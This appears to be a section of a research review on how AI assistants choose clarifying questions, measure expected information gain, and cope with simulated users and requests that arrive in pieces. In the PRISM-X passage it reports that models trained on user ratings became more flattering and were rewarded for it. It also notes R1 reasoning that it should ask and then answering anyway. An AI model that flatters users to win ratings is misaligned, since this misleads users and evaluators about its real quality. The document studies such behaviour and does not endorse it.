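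The score also depended on which model played the user. A version of Gemma trained for this role found answers in the profiles that the larger Gemini model missed, which raised the scores of both the trained and the untrained questioner.

### Equal information, unequal value

De Lima and Yang object to judging a question by how much information its answer provides. A recruiter could ask whether a candidate is willing to relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Either answer could provide one bit, but only the answer about relocation is likely to matter to the recruiter.

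Narrowing the target solves the problem in this example, as it did for the zookeeper in the first section. If the recruiter wants to know whether the candidate would accept a job in another city, the coffee question has an EIG of about zero.

The objection is stronger for interviews where nobody can name the target or the decision in advance. If a candidate mentions having worked at NASA, a good interviewer may want to hear more, even though no list of targets written beforehand would have included it. De Lima and Yang argue that the asker then has to judge which information is worth pursuing.

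Language models differ widely in how they judge whether an argument is worth pursuing in a given discussion. De Lima and Yang gave 11 open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families the argument that a multi-party system makes it harder to pass policies. All 11 judged it worth pursuing in a discussion of multi-party systems. For a discussion of whether to oppose collectivism, Llama 3.3 70B gave the same argument a score of 1.00, while the three Qwen2.5 models gave it almost zero.

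These differences added up in simulated interviews. At each of 100 steps, the model chose one of seven possible opinions to ask about, and a program confirmed it with 50% probability. Phi-4-mini covered an average of 23 topics, compared with 45 for Qwen2.5-14B and 33 for random choice.

The experiment shows that the choice of model affects what an interview covers. It doesn't show which model interviews best, because no person judged whether the information was valuable. Human interviewers might also disagree as much as the models did. The instructions had a large effect too. Qwen2.5-14B gave much lower priority to opinions similar to ones it had already confirmed, but only when the prompt stated that repetition was less valuable.

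An assistant usually learns a person's tastes in order to predict a choice, which gives its questions a clearer purpose than those in an open interview. *VISTA* (2026) selects each survey question by how much the answer should reveal about the person's answers to particular later questions, rather than about their whole set of values.

VISTA also accounts for users' limited patience by ending the survey when the best remaining question would provide less than a fixed fraction of the information expected from the best first question. With a fraction of one tenth and a first question worth 0.5 bits, the survey would end once every remaining question was worth less than 0.05 bits. The number of questions can differ from person to person. This rule applies only once a survey is under way, so it can't be used to determine whether a request justifies interrupting the user.

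### Simulated users and real people

Of the experiments in this section that scored an asker's questions, only those on GATE and OPEN used human participants, and both relied on GPT-4. Language models played the user in the film, hidden-preference and profile experiments, and also in *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026). *GUIDE* combines Bayesian question selection with a language model and reports better investment recommendations after the first few questions.

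*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how well simulated users stand in for people. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then played each person in the same experiment, using information about them that included preferences they had given two years earlier.

The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the people did. But they reproduced individual judgements poorly, scoring far below a benchmark based on how consistent people were with themselves. They also chose different topics from the real participants and varied much less.

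This suggests that simulated users are more useful for comparing methods, such as BED-LLM and direct prompting, than for estimating how well a method learns one person's taste. Even a comparison could be misleading if the simulation suits one method better than another.

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found that the simulated participants exaggerated their preferences, which made those preferences easier to infer. In the earlier OPEN example, doubling every persona's weights would raise the EIG of the question about science and cooking from 0.44 to 0.72 bits. A method tuned on such simulated users would overestimate how much it learns from each real person's answer and might stop asking questions too soon.

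Simulated users also behave differently from people in conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong, and many gave higher ratings. A model may therefore succeed with such users without asking good questions. The hidden-preference benchmark reduces this risk by having the user reveal preferences only in reply to questions, but its simulated user still recognised "avoids spicy food" as a dietary restriction every time, which a person might not do.

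Simulated users can make an assistant look worse than it is, as well as better. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on shopping tasks. The simulations underestimated the assistant's success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Using a different model to simulate the user changed the success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

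The human results in PRISM-X raise further doubt about how much an assistant gains from learning individual tastes. People preferred a model trained on their own earlier ratings to an untrained one, but a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings did almost as well against the untrained one. Both trained models were also more flattering, which people rewarded, so a high rating from a real user does not prove that the assistant has learned what that user wants.

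People seem willing to answer questions. Respondents to the PRISM-X survey were more favourable towards systems that ask about their preferences than towards systems that infer them from past chats or personal details. Participants in the GATE experiment found interviews less work than writing instructions. But the researchers paid participants in both studies, so the results are weak evidence of how many questions an ordinary user would tolerate.

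## Clarifying an incomplete request before acting on it

The purpose of an interview is to collect information, but when an assistant has a task to complete, each question delays the task. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review". The review could be a board meeting or an engineering team's discussion of a failed launch, which would require very different memos.

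A model needs three skills to handle an incomplete request: noticing that the request has more than one reading, choosing a question that separates the readings, and changing course if the answer contradicts its first guess. Expected information gain (EIG) measures only how well the model chooses the question.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose misreading the request would waste 10 minutes, and asking a question would take 1 minute of the user's time and make the meaning clear. If the assistant is 70% confident in its reading, acting immediately wastes 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes on average, so asking saves 2 minutes. At 95% confidence, acting immediately wastes only half a minute on average, so asking takes more time than it saves.

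In general, asking pays if

$$(1 - p) \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the preferred reading is right, $L$ is the loss from a wrong reading and $c$ is the cost of the question. Here the break-even point is 90% confidence. This is the value of information from the first section, measured in minutes.

Expected information gain (EIG) doesn't determine the confidence below which a model should ask for clarification, because it ignores the consequences of a wrong guess. If a request has only two possible readings, a question that reveals the right one gains 0.88 bits when the model is 70% confident and 0.29 bits when it is 95% confident. Those figures would be the same if acting on the wrong reading wasted two hours, but asking would then be worthwhile at any confidence below about 99%.

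The rule also works only if $p$ is realistic. An assistant that claims 95% confidence but is right only 70% of the time would skip a question worth two minutes. The overconfidence of models in the Eleusis card game suggests this could happen often.

### Writing solutions first to find the best question

In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) suspected that models are better at solving problems than at asking about them. Their method therefore uses possible solutions as the candidates and otherwise works much like BED-LLM. The model writes several solutions that fit the request so far and proposes five questions. A program works out the answer each solution implies for each question, then asks the question with the highest EIG after subtracting a penalty for asking.

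In the experiments every question had the same cost, so the cost never affected the choice.

One of their programming tasks is to write a function that removes all numbers "that occur more than once" from a list and keeps the others in order. It is unclear whether [4, 4, 3, 5, 5] should become [3] or [4, 3, 5]. Suppose the model writes eight programs. Four delete every copy of a repeated number, two keep the first copy and two keep the last. The table shows what the programs return for three inputs the assistant could ask about.

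| Input | Delete every copy (4 programs) | Keep the first copy (2) | Keep the last copy (2) | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | 0 |
| [4, 4, 3, 5, 5] | [3] | [4, 3, 5] | [4, 3, 5] | 1.00 |
| [4, 3, 4] | [3] | [4, 3] | [3, 4] | 1.50 |

Asking what [4, 3, 4] should return is best because the answer distinguishes all three readings. The method can also ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether [4, 3, 4] should return [3], but this gains only 1 bit of information. Running the programs shows almost without error which answer each one implies, whereas BED-LLM has to rely on a language model's judgement.

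Kobalczyk and colleagues tested the method on 48 simple problems from HumanEval and 47 harder ones from APPS, two sets of programming tasks. For two very old models, the table gives the share of programs that passed hidden tests after four questions.

| Model and problems | Before any questions | Yes-or-no, model's own | Yes-or-no, highest EIG | Open, model's own | Open, highest EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
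| GPT-3.5-turbo, HumanEval | 44–47% | 70.8% | 85.6% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval | 70–71% | 79.6% | 81.5% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, APPS | 31–33% | 62.4% | 71.3% | 69.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, APPS | 35–36% | 62.9% | 75.3% | 75.1% | 87.2% |

In Kobalczyk and colleagues' experiments, calculating expected information gain helped GPT-4o-mini less than GPT-3.5-turbo on HumanEval, where GPT-4o-mini gained less than 2 points. On APPS, GPT-4o-mini gained more, about 12 points compared with 8 or 9. They conclude that the calculation helps more capable models less, but only the HumanEval results support this.

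Some of the improvement may be unrelated to unclear requests, because each answer becomes a test that later programs must pass, which removes faulty programs even when the request was clear. The EIG version also chose from five questions, while the comparison version asked the only one it wrote. In a separate game of Twenty Questions, the models picked from five questions themselves. GPT-4o-mini scored almost as well this way as with calculated EIG (6.6 against 6.8 on a ten-point scale), but GPT-3.5-turbo scored lower (5.1 against 6.2).

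The method is useful for learning a user's intent because its questions are about differences between outputs the assistant might produce. But as in the zookeeper example, a question with a high EIG can still be worthless, such as one about how the program should handle missing input when the user will always supply a list. The method also uses a fixed number of questions, so it doesn't determine whether a request needs clarification or when to stop asking.

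### Recognising the gap and answering anyway

*Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning models ask for missing information when a mathematics problem is incomplete. QuestBench told models to pick the missing fact from a list, but here they could write anything, and one of the two prompts contained only the problem.

The researchers created 1,311 incomplete problems by removing either a necessary fact or the question itself from existing ones. In one, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre, and the model has to give the length of a hallway without knowing how long the robot takes to cross it.

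The five models were DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 Plus, o3-mini, Grok 3 mini and Claude 3.7, all much older than those in use in December 2026. When the prompt contained only a problem with a missing fact, they asked for information in 19% to 34% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the problems. Telling them to ask if necessary raised this to between 44% and 56%, but they then also asked for information on up to 8% of complete problems.

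DeepSeek R1 judged that 86% to 95% of the questions the models asked addressed the missing fact. A researcher who scored only these questions would rate the models highly and overlook the many problems on which they asked nothing.

DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Plus also made their reasoning available. In 19% to 28% of the cases where they failed to ask for a missing fact, the need to ask appeared in their reasoning. The true share could be higher, because the judge read only the first ten steps of long reasoning. In one case, R1's reasoning included a draft question and the conclusion that requesting more details was best, but its response gave an answer instead.

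In about three-quarters of the failures, the model tried to fill the gap in its reasoning, for instance by assuming a value. Huang, Qin and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models notice incomplete problems but prefer to solve them. That conclusion slightly overstates the evidence, since a model can try several values without realising that only the user knows the right one.

On the easier problems, models that answered without asking for a missing fact also wrote between 1.3 and 2.6 times as much reasoning as they did on complete problems. The burden of asking a question should therefore be weighed against this extra reasoning as well as the risk of a wrong answer.

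The researchers also trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, on R1's responses to complete and incomplete problems. They trained the first copy on only the final responses, and the second on R1's reasoning as well. On the easier problems with a missing fact, the first copy asked for clarification 78% of the time and the second 57%. The second copy solved 81% of the complete problems, compared with 73% for the first.

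This gives some support to the idea, raised in connection with the GRIL training method, that learning to reason towards an answer discourages asking. But R1's reasoning is far longer than its responses, so questions made up a much smaller part of what the second copy learned from. Giving questions more weight in that copy's training would show whether their smaller share explains the difference.

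For an assistant that already recognises the gap, better questions are not the remedy. It needs a reason to send the question it has.

### Search agents that ask rarely but well

The mathematics problems were incomplete from the start, but a request can also turn out to be ambiguous halfway through a task. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, which tests how web search agents handle this. Its 211 tasks, mostly in Chinese, contain 463 ambiguous points.

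One task asks about other games from the publisher of an award-winning game by the studio Pathea Games. Two of the studio's games, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*, have won awards. At each step the agent can search, ask the user or answer. If it asks a suitable question, a simulated user names the award, which identifies the game.

The table shows results for five of the eleven models, tested without a warning that the request might be ambiguous. The detection score is high only if the agent asks questions at the majority of the ambiguous points it reaches and rarely asks at clear ones. The last column gives the share of questions that were on target and led to a correct next step.

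| Asker | Correct final answers | Detection score | Questions per task | Questions on target | On target and led to progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1% | 61.9% | 0.84 | 93.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 64.5% | 0.81 | 87.8% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% | 48.9% | 0.58 | 92.0% | 88.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 39.6% | 0.61 | 78.6% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3% | 16.0% | 0.07 | 94.7% | 89.5% |

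The other six were GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5.1, MiMo-v2.5-Pro and Hunyuan-3.0-Preview. Stronger models were available by December 2026.

Qwen3.6-Max had the highest share of questions on target but the lowest detection score. It asked only 0.07 questions per task, or about 15 in total, perhaps in the most obvious cases. MiniMax-M2.7 asked almost nine times as often, but a smaller share of its questions were on target. When the prompt warned about ambiguity, Qwen3.6-Max asked six times as many questions as before and 90.8% were still on target, so its questions seem to be good.

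The warning raised the average detection score of ten models from 45.3% to 64.9%, but the share of correct final answers rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Tasks have about two ambiguous points on average, and missing one can make the final answer wrong.

Tao and colleagues also compared outcomes at 146 ambiguous points that nine of the models had all reached. Agents that searched and then asked got past the point 93.4% of the time. Those that guessed after three or fewer searches succeeded 56.5% of the time, and those that guessed after more searches succeeded 51.9% of the time. The researchers suggest that agents in the last group had often noticed several possible answers but kept searching instead of asking.

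The comparison probably overstates the benefit of asking, because the agents chose when to ask and may have searched longest at the hardest points. The simulated user also gave a clue the researchers had written to settle the ambiguity, but a real user might not remember which award the game won. Making agents ask at random points would give a fairer estimate.

The search agents had trouble with searching as well as with asking for clarification, though The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* attributes their failures to not asking. When the researchers removed the ambiguity, the five models they retested scored 27 to 40 points higher, but their scores still ranged from 43% for MiniMax-M2.7 to 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

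The value of a clarifying question depends on where in the task the ambiguity occurs. If an agent picks the wrong game at the first step, it can still find a publisher and continue without any sign of a mistake, but every later step is wasted. The same mistake near the end would waste much less, even though, with two equally likely games, the question has an EIG of 1 bit in both cases.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

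Asking only helps if the assistant can use the answer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete requests into pieces. In an example from the paper's 2025 version, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to find how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long before the boy is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the rates and the target of 60 in later messages.

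A simulated user revealed at most one piece of information per message, choosing one that fit the conversation, including any question the model had asked. A model that had not yet succeeded eventually received every piece whether or not it asked, so poor questions can't have left it without the information.

The experiment covered 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and six kinds of task, such as writing code and solving math problems. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, splitting the request across several messages lowered scores by an average of 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's math score fell from 90.2 to 64.3. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original scores, so the new wording explains little of the loss. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

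Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Each model was run ten times on each request. Scores on a model's better runs fell by only 16% on average, while the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models often filled in missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it. Early answers should not have lowered the score, since only the best answer in a conversation counted.

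A hint that the request might arrive in pieces raised scores by only about 1%. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every message helped more, by 15% to 20%, but did not restore the original scores.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) criticises the experiment for revealing the pieces in random order, which could make a request incoherent, so it uses a fixed, logical order in its own tests. However, both versions of the original paper describe a simulated user that picks the most natural next piece.

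Training may remove much of the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that five models, including Llama 3.1 8B, could recover most of the loss by learning from their own responses to complete requests. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) improved accuracy by training models to keep a short running summary of the conversation.

These results matter for any assistant that asks questions to learn what a user wants, because the user's answers also arrive in pieces. The assistant could ask informative questions, gather all the facts, and still produce a worse result than it would have from a single complete request. Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation with everything in one message. An assistant could do something similar by asking its questions before it attempts a solution, then restating the whole request.

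### Traces of the first reading

Lin and colleagues looked more closely at what happens when a user corrects the assistant's misunderstanding. In the memo example, the assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. When the user explains it is about a failed launch, the assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the optimistic tone of a board presentation.

The main experiment tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, on 290 writing, planning and coding tasks. Each task gave the same information in three ways. The table shows how often the final response did what the user wanted.

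| Order of the information | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarification first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous request first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

Both models did worst when they saw the ambiguous request first. Lin and colleagues argue that the models had adopted one interpretation and then revised their existing work instead of starting again. They acknowledge that a general sensitivity to the order of information could also explain the result.

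Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how much of the old reading remained in each final response. Coding had the highest average rating, 0.256, compared with 0.125 for writing, probably because an early assumption can shape a whole program, while a writer can change a sentence without touching the rest. In coding, the models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of cases but revised their work in only 86.4%.

These leftover assumptions probably explain only part of the failures. When the models worked from a summary of the conversation instead of the full text, the average rating for leftover assumptions rose from 0.177 to 0.228, but the success rate also rose, from 43.2% to 48.7%. If leftover assumptions were the main cause of failure, the success rate should have fallen.

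In a small test, instructing the model to discard earlier assumptions and rebuild its response removed the measured traces and raised success from 17.5% to 27.5%. These percentages are consistent with 7 and 11 successes in 40 attempts, and chance could easily explain a difference that small.

Asking before starting work more clearly kept models from committing to a wrong reading of the request. Without special instructions, the models asked in 15% of cases and committed to a wrong reading in 42.5%. When told to ask if uncertain, they asked every time and never committed to a wrong reading. But every request in the test was ambiguous, so the test did not penalize unnecessary questions.

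EIG does not capture this problem because it is calculated as if the asker updates its beliefs correctly after every answer. The question about the review gets the same score before and after the assistant writes the memo, although a late answer may have less effect on the result.

The earlier calculation can include this effect. Suppose that a correction works only half the time, and that a failed correction still wastes the full ten minutes. At 70% confidence, asking takes 1 minute, and failed corrections waste another 1.5 minutes on average. That is 2.5 minutes, compared with 3 for acting immediately, so the question saves half a minute instead of the two minutes it would save if corrections always worked. The break-even point falls from 90% confidence to 80%, so an assistant that is 85% confident should not ask, although it should if it could reliably use the answer.
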